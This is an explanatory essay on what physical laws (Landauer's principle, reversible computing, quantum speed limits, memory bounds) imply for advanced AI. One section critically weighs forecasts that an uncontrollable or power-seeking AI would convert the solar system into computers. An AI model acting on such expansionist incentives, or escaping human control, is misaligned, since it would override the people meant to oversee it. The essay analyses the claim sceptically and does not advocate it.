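# What physical limits alone tell us about the future of advanced AI

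## Separating physical limits from assumptions about goals

Physical limits on artificial intelligence are bounds that the laws of nature place on any thinking machine, whoever builds it and whatever it is for. They come from heat, the speed of light, quantum mechanics and the finite supply of matter and energy. Research on these limits predates modern AI. In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson described how a growing civilisation might eventually surround its star with an artificial habitat that captures the star's light. A year later Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the least heat a computer must release when it erases information. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), Seth Lloyd, an engineer at MIT, calculated that a one-kilogram computer limited only by physics could perform about 5 × 10^50 operations per second.

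Writers on the long-run future of AI rely on results like these partly because so little else about that future is certain. Nobody knows how a superintelligent AI, one far better than any human at nearly every task, would behave, but it could not travel faster than light. Many predictions that sound like physics also contain a claim about what goals AI systems will have. One example is "A superintelligent AI will turn the solar system into computers." Separating the physical claim in that prediction from the claim about goals requires some terms.

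### Energy, entropy, bits and goals

Energy is the capacity to move, heat or change something. It is measured in joules, and lifting an apple by a metre takes about one joule. A watt is one joule per second. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10^26 watts, where 10^26 is a 1 followed by 26 zeros. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so an estimate that is wrong by three orders of magnitude is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

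Machines use up order rather than energy, because the total amount of energy stays the same. Entropy measures disorder. It grows with the number of microscopic arrangements that would look the same from outside, and it never falls in an isolated system. Wright (2023) explains in *Application of the Thermodynamics of Radiation to Dyson Spheres as Work Extractors* that a joule of heat carries more entropy at a lower temperature. Suppose that machinery around the Sun takes in light at about 5,800 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and radiates heat at 290 kelvin, the temperature of a cool room. Every joule that comes in goes out again with about twenty times the entropy. The machinery can do something useful in between because the outgoing heat can carry this extra entropy.

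Negentropy is the gap between the entropy a system has and the most it could have. An engine can run on the temperature difference between a tank of hot water and a tank of cold water. Mixing the water conserves its energy but removes the negentropy, so the engine stops. Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, treat negentropy, rather than energy, as the resource a computer uses up, with one bit of negentropy needed to erase one bit of memory.

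A bit is the smallest unit of information, a 0 or a 1. A logical operation changes bits by a fixed rule. For example, NOT flips one bit, and AND takes two bits and gives 1 only if both are 1. AI developers usually count in FLOP instead. One FLOP is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 3.7 by 0.52. A chip uses hundreds or thousands of logical operations for each FLOP, depending on how many digits it keeps. We can therefore learn little about FLOP from a physical limit on logical operations until we also specify the chip.

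An agent is anything that chooses among actions according to what they will bring about, such as a person, a company or a chess program. An agent has a goal if it ranks outcomes and picks the actions that lead towards the higher-ranked ones. A chess program has the goal of winning in this sense, though it has no feelings about winning. It changes its reply when the opponent plays a different move, but it still steers towards a win. An agent's intelligence does not determine its goal. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, without specifying which goals.

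### Four kinds of claim

A ceiling is an amount that no system can exceed, whatever its goals. Scharf and Witkowski (2023), in *Rebuilding the Habitable Zone from the Bottom Up with Computational Zones*, calculated one for computing powered by the Sun. They assumed that collectors use 90% of the Sun's output, then divided that power by the minimum heat released by erasing one bit at 290 kelvin, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules by Landauer's principle. The result is roughly 10^47 erased bits per second. The calculation assumes nothing about goals, but it does depend on physical conditions. A colder computer has a higher ceiling, and this ceiling doesn't apply to a computer that avoids erasing bits.

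A feasibility estimate is a claim that someone could build something within known physics, given stated engineering assumptions. For example, *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) estimates that automated machinery could take the planet Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors in about 31 years.

An incentive claim is a claim that agents with any goal in a stated, broad class would have a reason to do something. An AI that wants to find as many prime numbers as possible has a reason to want more computers. An AI that wants to cure diseases probably does too, and the thesis of instrumental convergence extends the point to almost any goal. But other reasons may outweigh this one, and an agent may lack the means or permission to act. Forecasting what AI systems will in fact do therefore also requires premises about their actual goals and circumstances.

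The laws of physics rule out some actions, but they don't determine which of the remaining actions an agent will take. A claim that no agent can do something may therefore follow from physics alone, while a claim that every agent will do something usually also requires assumptions about the agents' goals. One exception is that any machine running steadily on starlight will radiate as much energy as it takes in. This follows from a physical limit, that no machine can store energy forever, so it holds whatever the machine's goals are.

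When physics allows more than one course of action, a single counterexample can disprove a claim about what every agent will do. Anders Sandberg, a researcher on the far future, gave a good one in an interview with 80,000 Hours. By his calculation, humanity could copy its minds into software and run them indefinitely on solar panels covering part of the Sahara. That future would break no law of physics and would leave the other planets untouched. Sandberg thinks it is slightly unlikely to last because someone would eventually want to explore space, which is an assumption about goals rather than a physical limit.

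The forum post *Prediction: any uncontrollable AI will turn earth into a giant computer* makes a claim about every uncontrollable AI. A commenter objected that a solid sphere is the worst possible shape for keeping computers cool, and the author replied that they meant only the surface. The cooling problem limits what shape the computer could take, but it has no bearing on whether every uncontrollable AI would build one.

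Some forecasts are called laws, which makes them easier to confuse with physical limits. Drexler's First Law, as Edge prints it, reads "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law." K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, may well be right, but his law is a forecast of what inventors will do. So is Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, which Lloyd calls "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature."

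Every physical limit depends on current physics being right. If some future theory allowed signals faster than light, limits that rest on the speed of light would no longer hold. A limit can also turn out to be wrong even when the laws behind it are right. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann supposed that every logical operation must release a minimum amount of heat. Landauer later showed that only operations that lose information, such as erasing, must do so. This narrowed the supposed limit without changing the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy never falls.

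### Exploratory engineering

Feasibility estimates come from what Drexler calls exploratory engineering, which means working out what known physics allows before anyone has the tools to build it. His favourite example is rocketry. Early in the twentieth century, nobody had the metalworking techniques to build a large space vehicle, but engineers understood the physics of rocket propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of big aluminium structures. Drexler recounts in Futurismic's *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (2009) that engineers who studied the matter were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

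The reasoning works like an existence proof in mathematics, and Dyson used that phrase in a 1966 essay that Wright quotes. Dyson described "crude and clumsy methods" for enormous projects such as taking planets apart. If a clumsy method would work, the project is possible, and a more elegant method can only make it easier. But the failure of one clumsy design doesn't show that a project is impossible, because another design might work.

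The method is only as reliable as the physics it uses, so Szabo (1994), in *Theoretical Applied Science*, restricts it to mature, well-tested laws and conservative design margins. This excludes wormholes, because the theory behind them is too new, and dramatic breakthroughs in long-range weather forecasting, because they would require new science and not just better engineering. Szabo also states that such work shows what can happen and does not predict that it will.

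In practice, arguments from physical limits also rely on assumptions that are not physics. Armstrong and Sandberg openly assume that humans will eventually be able to do under their own control anything that happens in nature, and that they can automate any task that anyone can perform. Living cells support the first assumption, since they already copy themselves and build large structures out of dirt and sunlight. The second depends on progress in AI and robotics. It looks much more plausible in 2026 than it did in 2013, but it is still uncertain.

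Rocketry makes exploratory engineering look better at prediction than it is, because people remember the rockets that flew. Drexler's own best-known proposal is a harder test. It described machines the size of molecules, built atom by atom, that could manufacture almost anything. Drexler developed the idea in the 1980s and 1990s. The physicist Richard Jones, a critic, granted in Soft Machines' *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems* that the proposals "do not obviously break physical laws" but saw serious difficulties with them. The statistician Cosma Shalizi found Drexler's vision convincing around 1990 and later gave it up. In a July 2026 update to the notebook page *Nanotechnology* (1995), Shalizi writes that molecular technology exists and keeps improving, but along "wet, stochastic and dirty" lines, closer to biology than to clockwork. Perhaps somebody will build Drexler's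 machines one day, but forty years on the field has gone another way, and that didn't require a law of physics forbidding them.

Physical limits also leave timing open. *My Critique Of Drexler*, a post on the economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, accepts Drexler's physics but points out that it implies little about how fast technology will advance. The same physics is consistent with technology growing at today's rate and reaching the limits in a few centuries, or growing a tenth as fast and taking millennia.

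### Will a superintelligent AI turn the solar system into computers?

Some people make this prediction seriously. The forum essay *on eating the sun* argues that advanced AI will turn at least half of the Sun's mass-energy into machines, probably within 10,000 years. (Mass-energy is matter measured by its equivalent energy under E = mc².) The general prediction has at least six premises.

| Premise | Kind |
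|---|---|
| The solar system holds enough matter and energy for vastly more computing than exists today. | Physical |
| More matter and energy allow more computing, up to some ceiling. | Physical |
| Machines can dismantle planets, and perhaps the Sun, and make computers out of them. | Engineering |
| An AI able to direct that work comes to exist, and nobody stops it. | Engineering and circumstance |
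| The AI wants something that ever more computing keeps serving. | Goal |
| It wants nothing else strongly enough to leave the planets alone. | Goal |

The first premise is safe. The second is true, but its implications depend on which resource runs out first. If that resource is sunlight, a fairly thin swarm of collectors and computers already catches nearly all of it. Wright found that adding further shells that run on the first shell's waste heat gives little or no computing advantage, so an AI limited by sunlight would have no use for most of the solar system's matter. *on eating the sun* predicts that an AI would use far more matter because it follows Lloyd in tying a computer's top speed to its total mass-energy. It also assumes reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits and so need not use up that energy quickly. Whether the prediction covers a sliver of the solar system or nearly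 all of it therefore depends on whether reversible computers work on a huge scale, which is an engineering question.

Armstrong and Sandberg's Mercury estimate is the most explicit one for the dismantling itself. It starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on the planet's surface. They assume that the collectors deliver a third of the sunlight they catch as useful energy, that a tenth of this goes into throwing material into space, that half of Mercury is suitable material, and that turning rock into a collector in its proper orbit takes five years. Each new collector powers more mining, so the work grows exponentially, and most of the planet disappears in the last four years. Energy is no obstacle, because pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes about 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in 80 minutes. The weak points are the reliance on fully automated mines and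 factories, and practical problems such as cooling the planet's core. The 31 years are counted from the first square kilometre of panels, and the estimate doesn't cover when anyone will lay it.

The Sun would be harder to dismantle. One commenter on *on eating the sun* estimated that pulling it apart would take as much energy as it emits in about 20 million years, though perhaps half of that energy is already there as heat. Finishing within 10,000 years would then take roughly a thousand times the Sun's present power. Another commenter replied that fusing a kilogram of hydrogen could lift more than a kilogram off the Sun, so the process could power itself. The physics seems right, but the reactors would still have to be designed.

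The essay argues that a single dominant AI would want new technology soon, and could later convert its machines into something else if it changed its mind. It also argues that rival AIs would each want more machines than the others. Both claims are reasonable, but they are about incentives rather than physical limits. One commenter doubted that an AI that seized control would necessarily care about conquering the most distant stars. An AI with a task it can finish has less reason to keep building. Humans might also stay in charge, and many of them might want to keep the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg separated the engineering from the question of goals. They assumed a "collective burning desire" to colonise the universe, worked out the engineering, and only then argued that some civilisations would have such a desire.

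Several conclusions do not depend on the two premises about goals. No AI can get more than about 10^47 bit erasures per second out of sunlight at room temperature. An AI on Earth cannot begin dismantling Neptune within an hour of deciding to, because light takes about four hours to get there. If the engineering assumptions hold, an automated industry could surround the Sun with collectors within decades of starting. An AI that wanted as much computing as it could get would have a reason to start, but without the goal premises we cannot conclude that any AI will.

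The goal that a forecast adds to physical limits can be a person's as well as an AI's. In 2026 SpaceX announced plans for up to a million satellites working as data centres in orbit. In a memo quoted by Universe Today, its chief executive, Elon Musk, called this "a first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization", meaning one that harnesses the full power of its star. A forecast based on Musk's goal would need evidence about SpaceX's money, its rivals and its regulators.

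## The heat cost of erasing information

The ceiling of roughly 10^47 bit erasures per second for a computer running on sunlight depends on the least heat that erasing a bit can release. Under Landauer's principle, this minimum is kT ln 2, where T is the temperature, in kelvin, of the surroundings that absorb the heat. Boltzmann's constant, k, converts temperature into energy and equals 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. The natural logarithm of 2, ln 2, is about 0.693.

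### From two states to one

*Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) uses a simple memory to derive the minimum heat released by erasing a bit. A particle sits in one of two dips separated by a barrier, with the left dip representing 0 and the right dip representing 1. A system with W equally likely states has an entropy of k ln W, so if the particle is equally likely to be in either dip, the memory has an entropy of k ln 2.

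Resetting the memory to 0 leaves the particle in the left dip wherever it started. Only one state is then possible, so the memory's entropy falls from k ln 2 to k ln 1, which is zero. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at temperature T gain Q/T of entropy when they absorb heat Q, so Q must be at least kT ln 2.

At 300 kelvin, the temperature of a warm room, erasing one bit releases at least 2.9 × 10^-21 joules of heat. One joule is therefore enough to erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits, or about 44 billion gigabytes. The derivation does not depend on what the memory is made of, so the limit holds for silicon, neurons or anything else.

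Logic gates can lose information too, as resetting a bit does. If an AND gate outputs 0, its inputs could have been 00, 01 or 10. With random inputs, two bits of information go in and about 0.81 bits come out, so a gate that discards its inputs must release at least 1.19 times kT ln 2 of heat.

The minimum heat is lower if the erasure is unreliable. If the procedure puts the bit in the right state a fraction r of the time, the minimum is kT[ln 2 + r ln r + (1 − r) ln(1 − r)]. At 90% reliability this is 0.37 kT, a little over half the minimum for perfectly reliable erasure. At 50% it is zero, because leaving the memory alone would do equally well.

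Erasing a bit in an uneven memory can also seem to break the limit. The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) describes experiments on memories that hold a particle in one of two unequal dips, where an erasure can take less work than kT ln 2. When the particle ends up in the wider dip, it has more possible positions, so the memory keeps some of the entropy. The machine does the saved work later, when it writes bits into the narrower dip.

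### Laboratory tests

For fifty years nobody could measure heat on this scale. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, measured it using a silica bead two thousandths of a millimetre across, suspended in water. A laser beam switching between two points 10,000 times a second held the bead and created the two dips. To erase the bit, the team weakened the laser to lower the barrier, moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead to the chosen side, and raised the barrier again. A fast camera tracked the bead, and the team calculated the heat from its path and the drag force, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

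As the team lengthened the cycles to tens of seconds, the average heat fell to kT ln 2 and levelled off. Some individual runs produced less heat than this limit because random kicks from water molecules pushed the bead the right way, but the average did not. The experiment was fairly rough, since the bead ended up on the correct side at most about 95% of the time and the team did not measure the heat from lowering and raising the barrier, which they later estimated by simulation at about a tenth of the limit.

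Newer tests are more precise. In *Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure*, Barros, Whitelam and colleagues (2026) used a microscopic flexible beam in air at room temperature. A controller tracked which way the beam bent and switched a voltage to match, so the beam behaved as if it had two resting positions. Slow erasures reached kT ln 2 with an uncertainty of 1%.

In the same experiment, the work needed above the minimum was inversely proportional to the time taken for fairly slow erasures, so halving the time doubled the extra work. The beam vibrates 1,090 times a second, and the extra work is about 4.2 kT divided by the number of vibrations the erasure lasts. An erasure lasting 42 vibrations, or 39 milliseconds, takes about 14% more work than the minimum.

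When an erasure lasts less than about two vibrations of the beam, the rule changes, because the beam has no time to pass heat to the air and the work warms the beam instead. Squeezing two states into one then takes at least kT of work on average, rather than 0.69 kT, and friction adds more. Barros and colleagues used a neural network to look for better ways to erase quickly. For an erasure lasting a single vibration, the network's procedure needed a quarter of the work of the simple one. The extra work needed to erase quickly depends on the device, since a small memory that sheds heat quickly can erase quickly. The bead needed tens of seconds to get near the limit, while the beam needs a fraction of a second.

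In one experiment, described in *Fooling the Landauer bound with a demon biased thermal bath*, Dago and Bellon (2026) erased bits using an average of 78% of kT ln 2, which is below the limit. They used a similar beam but set the controller to switch the voltage slightly late whenever the beam crossed the middle. Each late switch drew a little energy out of the beam's motion. This cooled the beam, and a colder bit takes less energy to erase.

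But a controller can switch late only if it keeps a record of which side the beam came from, and that record is one bit of information stored outside the system Dago and Bellon measured. They point out that if the delay is very long, the beam stays on its original side until the end, the measured work falls to zero, and erasing the controller's record takes the full kT ln 2.

The "demon" in the paper's title comes from a nineteenth-century thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell, in which a tiny creature sorts fast molecules from slow ones by opening and closing a trapdoor. This seems to create a useful temperature difference without using energy. The standard answer is that the demon must eventually clear its memory of which molecule was which, and clearing it takes at least as much energy as the temperature difference can supply.

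The limit, kT ln 2, is lower for very cold memories because T is smaller. In *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit*, Fridman, Keren and colleagues (2026) pushed single vortices (tiny whirlpools of current in a superconductor) back and forth between two resting places a few nanometres apart in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. At low speeds, some vortices needed less work per cycle than kT ln 2. This doesn't break the limit, because at those speeds the vortex hops between the two places by itself and so cannot store a bit. In their simulation of a proper erasure from an unknown state, the work stayed above the limit at every speed. At 150,000 cycles a second, where the vortex does hold its bit, they estimate that the work is about five times the limit.

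Refrigeration cancels much of this gain. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules of work to move one joule of heat from 4.2 kelvin to 300 kelvin. Adding that work brings the minimum energy for an erasure back to exactly the room-temperature figure, and real refrigerators need much more work. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, warns that cooling considerably shrinks the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips.

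Physicists have also tested the principle in quantum systems, including single trapped ions and magnetic molecules. In *Experimentally probing Landauer's principle in the quantum many-body regime* (2024, published in *Nature Physics* in 2025), Aimet, Tajik and colleagues used two long, thin clouds of ultracold rubidium atoms. Atoms could pass between the clouds until the team raised a barrier between them. The team let the clouds evolve for up to 65 milliseconds, then released the atoms and photographed the pattern they made as they overlapped. The team treated one stretch of the clouds as the system and the rest as its surroundings, and checked a generalised Landauer equation, which relates the system's change in entropy to the energy it gives to the surroundings. The data fitted the theory. The experiment did not erase a bit, so it supports the thermodynamics behind the principle more than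 the specific figure of kT ln 2.

The minimum heat released by erasing a single bit seems to be the same for quantum and classical bits, though the heat beyond that minimum can differ. *Quantum vs Classical Erasure* (2026) is subtitled "Equal Bounds but Unequal Costs". According to *Counterfactuals in Macroscopic Quantum Physics* (2025), erasing a quantum bit in a limited time can release extra heat because of coherence, the property that lets a quantum bit be in a blend of 0 and 1.

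### Computing without erasing

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a colleague of Landauer's at IBM, showed that a computer can carry out any computation without erasing anything, as long as its gates keep enough information to run backwards. An XOR gate, for example, gives 1 when its two inputs differ. If it outputs only that result, the inputs can't be recovered. If it also outputs the first input, the second can be worked out from the two outputs. An AND gate can be made reversible in the same way, but it needs a third wire.

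The extra outputs accumulate, and erasing them at the end would release as much heat as erasing them along the way. Bennett's solution was to have the computer run the program forwards while recording every step, copy the answer into blank memory, and then run the program backwards. The backward run undoes the record step by step until the memory that held it is blank again, leaving only the original input and the answer.

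If a program takes a billion steps, loses one bit per step and produces a 64-bit answer, an ordinary computer running it must release the heat from a billion erasures. A reversible computer only has to release the heat from at most 64 erasures when the answer is eventually cleared, plus any heat from clearing the input. It also takes about twice as many steps and needs memory for a billion-bit record. Clearing the record in stages saves memory but requires repeating some of the work.

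Landauer's principle therefore limits erasure, and it limits computation only when computation erases.

### Errors bring some erasure back

In any computer, heat jostles the atoms and occasionally flips a bit. Suppose a computer guards against this by keeping three copies of each bit. When one copy flips, the computer compares all three, records which one disagrees and flips it back. The record is new, unpredictable information. Running the program backwards will not clear it, because the program did not produce the error, so the computer has to erase the record before it can reuse that memory.

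The minimum heat released by correcting errors depends on how unpredictable the errors are. If 1% of bits flip between one check and the next, there are about 0.08 bits of unpredictable information per bit, and correcting the errors releases at least 0.08 kT ln 2 of heat per bit. If one bit in a million flips, the minimum is about 0.00002 kT ln 2 per bit.

Engineers can make such flips rare by raising the barrier between 0 and 1. With a barrier of 8 kT, the silica bead would have jumped across by itself about once every 3,000 seconds. Each additional kT multiplies the waiting time by about 2.7. For one of the vortex memories, Fridman and colleagues used simulations to estimate a spontaneous hop rate of 10^-45 per second, which is practically never. But taller barriers generally require stronger signals to push bits across them, and a reversible computer has to recover nearly all of that signal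 energy. Hanninen, Snider and Lent (2014) similarly point out that a circuit's signal must always stay well above the background noise, which sets a lower limit on the heat.

### Reversible chips

In an ordinary chip, a 1 is electric charge on a wire. When the 1 changes to a 0, the chip drains the charge away and all its energy becomes heat. A reversible chip is designed to recover the charge. It raises and lowers the voltage gradually, and a circuit called a resonator stores the returning energy and reuses it on the next cycle. Engineers call this adiabatic switching.

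According to *RENESIS* (2026), a paper on software for designing reversible circuits, a chip has a route for retrieving the charge only if the circuit un-computes the bit. A chip that erases the bit instead therefore loses the whole signal energy, which is far more than kT ln 2. This makes reversible logic useful in practice long before a chip gets near Landauer's limit, although it requires extra wires and circuitry for un-computing and produces leftover outputs.

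Reversible chips also have to run slowly to save energy, because the energy lost per operation falls roughly in proportion to speed. FirstPrinciples reports an example from Hannah Earley, co-founder of the reversible-computing company Vaire, in which a chip at half the clock speed draws a quarter of the power, so two such chips do the work of one fast chip for half the power. By the same arithmetic, cutting power use a hundredfold would take a hundred times as many chips. Quanta Magazine (2025) calls AI the most promising application of reversible computing, because AI systems already split their calculations across many processors. Slowing the chips further eventually stops saving energy, because transistors leak a little current all the time, and a slower operation leaks for longer.

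Engineers have known since the early 1990s that ordinary chip technology can do adiabatic switching. But Frank, Brocato and colleagues (2020), in *Reversible computing with fast, fully static, fully adiabatic CMOS*, note that almost none of the designs described as adiabatic in the research literature are fully adiabatic, which limits their energy savings.

In August 2025, Vaire's test chip Ice River drew about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives an energy recovery factor of 1.41 for the chip's adder and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors, at 500 million cycles a second. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor as the energy that drives the logic divided by the energy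 lost per cycle. The adder therefore recovered 29% of the energy, which agrees with the Science News figure, and the capacitor array recovered 44%.

This result is real but small in scale. The chip's logic consisted of adders and shift registers, which pass bits along, and Earley said in eeNews Europe's *Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy* that the team had kept it simple and unoptimised to concentrate on the resonator. In April 2026 the analyst Jon Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's silicon as proof of concept rather than something for commercial use. A 30% saving is also far from beating Landauer's limit, which is hundreds or thousands of times below the energy use of ordinary chips. The exception that Bennett found remains sound in theory, but nobody has yet built a useful computer that uses it to beat the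 limit.

### Norton's case against the principle

John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, thinks physicists have never properly proved Landauer's principle. In *A Hot Mess* (2019), he makes two main objections.

The first is about entropy. A memory holding a bit stays in one definite state, even if nobody knows which. A memory that wandered between 0 and 1 would be useless. Norton argues that k ln W gives a thermodynamic entropy only when the system actually moves among its W states. If so, the memory has the same entropy before and after erasure. In the usual laboratory procedure, entropy of k ln 2 appears when someone lowers the barrier and lets the particle move freely between the two states. Norton sees this as a feature of that procedure that another might avoid.

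Andrew Jordan and Sreenath Manikandan replied in Inference (2019), the magazine that published Norton's essay. They argue that a machine can move a particle from right to left without lowering the barrier only if the particle is known to be on the right. A particle on the left would need a different routine, and to choose between routines the machine has to hold a copy of the bit. Moving the particle then doesn't erase the information, because the copy remains. They add that erasing a bit with less than kT ln 2 of work would allow a machine that breaks the second law. Suppose a machine slides a partition into a box holding one molecule and records which side the molecule is on. The molecule can then push the partition outwards and do kT ln 2 of work, using heat from the surroundings. If clearing the record took less work than that, the cycle could run forever and turn heat at a single temperature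 into work.

Norton answered that ordinary computers may use one routine for all data, but that nobody has shown that every possible erasing device must. Jordan and Manikandan have the stronger argument, since Norton offers no worked-out device that erases unknown bits with less heat than the principle requires. But he is right that the burden of proof falls on those who call the principle universal.

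Norton's second objection is that random thermal motion can undo any process at the scale of a single molecule. Norton calculates that a step must create entropy of k ln 20, or about 3k, to be 20 times as likely to finish as to slip back to its start. That is more than four times Landauer's k ln 2. The requirement applies to every step, including logically reversible ones, whatever the computer is calculating. On these figures, the one-molecule engine would use more work than it produces even before its record was erased.

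Jordan and Manikandan treat such fluctuations as a practical nuisance that slow, careful operation can reduce as far as anyone likes. The philosopher Wayne Myrvold took them more seriously and in 2021 published a proof of Landauer's principle that doesn't assume perfectly reversible processes. Myrvold and Norton (2023) wrote jointly, in *On Norton's "…Shook…" and Myrvold's "Shakin' …"*, that this proof is compatible with Norton's result, though it seems at first to refute it. Myrvold counts only the entropy created in the memory and its heat bath, while Norton also includes the equipment that drives the change.

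The laboratory tests have the same gap. In a 25-second erasure of the silica bead, the laser put out more than a third of a joule, about 10^20 times the heat the experiment was designed to detect. A better apparatus could avoid most of that waste, but Norton claims that some of it is unavoidable.

The two objections have opposite consequences for a ceiling on erasure. If thermal motion adds unavoidable heat, then Landauer's figure is too low and the true ceiling is stricter, so predictions that rely on Landauer's ceiling are still safe. Reversible computing would be affected most, because each of its steps would have to release some minimum heat. That minimum might be small per bit, however, because Norton's formula depends on the odds of completing a step, and a single clock that moved millions of bits together could perhaps spread the heat among them. Only the first objection could raise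 the ceiling, and that would take a device that erases unknown bits with less than kT ln 2 of heat per bit, counting every record.

### What the principle forbids

A machine that gives off P watts of heat into surroundings at temperature T can erase at most P/(kT ln 2) bits per second. At 300 kelvin, that limit is 3.5 × 10^20 bits per second per watt. Colder surroundings would raise it, but better software or a cleverer design would not. A machine that cannot shed heat gets hotter as it erases.

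The limit is also unavoidable for any machine, including a superintelligent AI, that keeps learning about an unpredictable world with a finite memory. Running a program backwards clears only data that the program can recompute, which excludes the noise in a camera image. Once its memory is full, such a machine must erase old data as fast as it stores new data, releasing at least kT ln 2 of heat for each bit that remains after the data is compressed as far as possible.

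Landauer's principle doesn't limit how much a machine can compute between erasures, so two AI systems with the same power supply could differ enormously in how much reasoning they get from each erased bit. The principle also doesn't set a maximum speed for logical steps or a maximum size for a memory. Those limits come from quantum mechanics and gravity.

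## Limits on the speed and memory of any computer

A computer that never erased anything could escape Landauer's limit on heat, but it would still need time for each step and something physical to store each bit. Quantum mechanics limits how fast the steps can be, and entropy limits how much the computer can store. Claims that no computer could ever finish some enormous calculation usually rest on one of these three limits.

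### Bremermann's limit

In 1962 Hans Bremermann conjectured that no computer, living or artificial, can process more than a fixed number of bits per second per kilogram of its mass. A computer has to represent its data physically, for example by how much energy some part of it holds. The total energy in a machine of mass m is mc², which is 9 × 10^16 joules for one kilogram. Heisenberg's uncertainty relation for energy and time, ΔE Δt ≥ h, where h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10^-34 joule-seconds), seems to imply that a measurement lasting a time Δt cannot determine an energy more precisely than h/Δt. So in one second the machine can distinguish at most mc²/h units of energy. If each unit carries one bit, the limit is mc²/h bits per second, or about 1.4 × 10^50 for one kilogram.

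The step about measurement is weak, because the energy-time relation does not set a minimum time for measuring an energy. Lloyd calls it a fallacy to think that it does. Deffner and Campbell (2017) explain in *Quantum speed limits* that the relation differs from the better-known one for position and momentum, because time is not a property of a particle that an experimenter can measure, as position is. In 1945 Leonid Mandelstam and Igor Tamm worked out that the relation means a system whose energy has a small spread must change slowly.

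Bremermann (1967), in *Quantum noise and information*, reached the same figure by a second argument, based on signals. A signal of frequency f comes in packets of energy hf, and no packet can hold more than the machine's total energy, mc², so f cannot exceed mc²/h. Physicists heavily criticised this work too. But Bekenstein and Schiffer (1990), in *Quantum Limitations on the Storage and Transmission of Information*, consider it partly vindicated, because other arguments also lead to a limit on communication proportional to energy.

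Gorelik (2009), in *Bremermann's Limit and cGh-physics*, separately objected that the formula ignores the computer's size. The formula allows a computer with the Earth's mass to process about 10^75 bits per second. If that machine handled one bit at a time, each step would last 10^-75 seconds, which is too short for even light to cross the machine, as a signal must during each step. Shrinking the machine shortens the trip, but if it shrinks too far it collapses into a black hole. From these requirements, Gorelik finds that no one-bit-at-a-time machine of any mass can exceed about 10^43 bits per second. The fastest such machine would have a mass of about 55 millionths of a gram, since a lighter one has too little energy and a heavier one has to be too wide. A machine that does many steps at once can still process more bits per second in total, so Bremermann's figure needed a better derivation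 rather than a much lower value.

### The Margolus-Levitin bound

The better derivation starts from the minimum time a system needs to change into a state that a measurement could always tell apart from its starting state. Quantum mechanics can give this time exactly. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 is one such change. Mandelstam and Tamm found that any such change takes at least h/4ΔE, where ΔE is the spread in the system's energy. This doesn't set a maximum speed for a given amount of energy, because the spread can be enormous while the average stays small.

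In 1998 Margolus and Levitin proved, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, that the time a system takes to become fully distinguishable from its starting state is also at least h/4E, where E is its average energy above the lowest it can have. The proof is short. Quantum mechanics describes a system as a blend of states with definite energies E₁, E₂ and so on, with weights p₁, p₂ and so on that add up to 1. Each state in the blend turns like a clock hand, and in time t the state with energy Eₙ turns through an angle x = 2πEₙt/h. The system is fully distinguishable from its starting state when the weighted hands cancel out, which means that the weighted averages of cos x and sin x are both zero.

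For any x ≥ 0, cos x is at least 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). At the moment of cancellation, the cosines and the sines each average to zero, so taking the weighted average of both sides gives 0 ≥ 1 − (2/π)(2πEt/h), which simplifies to t ≥ h/4E.

Some systems reach this bound. A system in an equal superposition of states with energies zero and 2E flips in exactly h/4E, then returns to its original state after the same time again. A long calculation has to keep moving into new states, and Margolus and Levitin showed that it can do this at most half as fast, taking at least h/2E per state. One extra joule can therefore add at most about 3 × 10^33 operations per second to a computer.

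### Lloyd's one-kilogram computer

Lloyd applied the faster rate, 4E/h, to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass-energy to compute, and got 5.4258 × 10^50 operations per second. This is exactly four times Bremermann's figure, so if we read Bremermann's limit as a limit on bit flips, it was slightly too strict. The machine's design does not change the total, because spreading the energy over a thousand logic gates instead of one makes each gate a thousand times slower.

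The same kilogram also has limited memory. A system with W distinguishable states can store log₂ W bits, and its greatest possible entropy, S, is k ln W, so it can hold at most S/(k ln 2) bits. Lloyd estimated S for a kilogram of energy in a one-litre box by treating the contents as light in thermal equilibrium. This gives a temperature of about 590 million kelvin and a memory of 2.13 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle raises the memory only slowly, since 10,000 times as many kinds would raise it tenfold.

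This estimate covers only one kind of contents, and the general ceiling on memory is far higher. Jacob Bekenstein conjectured that an object's energy and radius alone set a maximum on its entropy. As Bekenstein and Schiffer explain, the idea came from the study of black holes, because without such a maximum, dropping ordinary matter into a black hole could break the second law of thermodynamics. For an energy E inside a radius R, the maximum is 4π²RE/(hc ln 2) bits. A one-kilogram, one-litre sphere could hold no more than about 1.6 × 10^42 bits.

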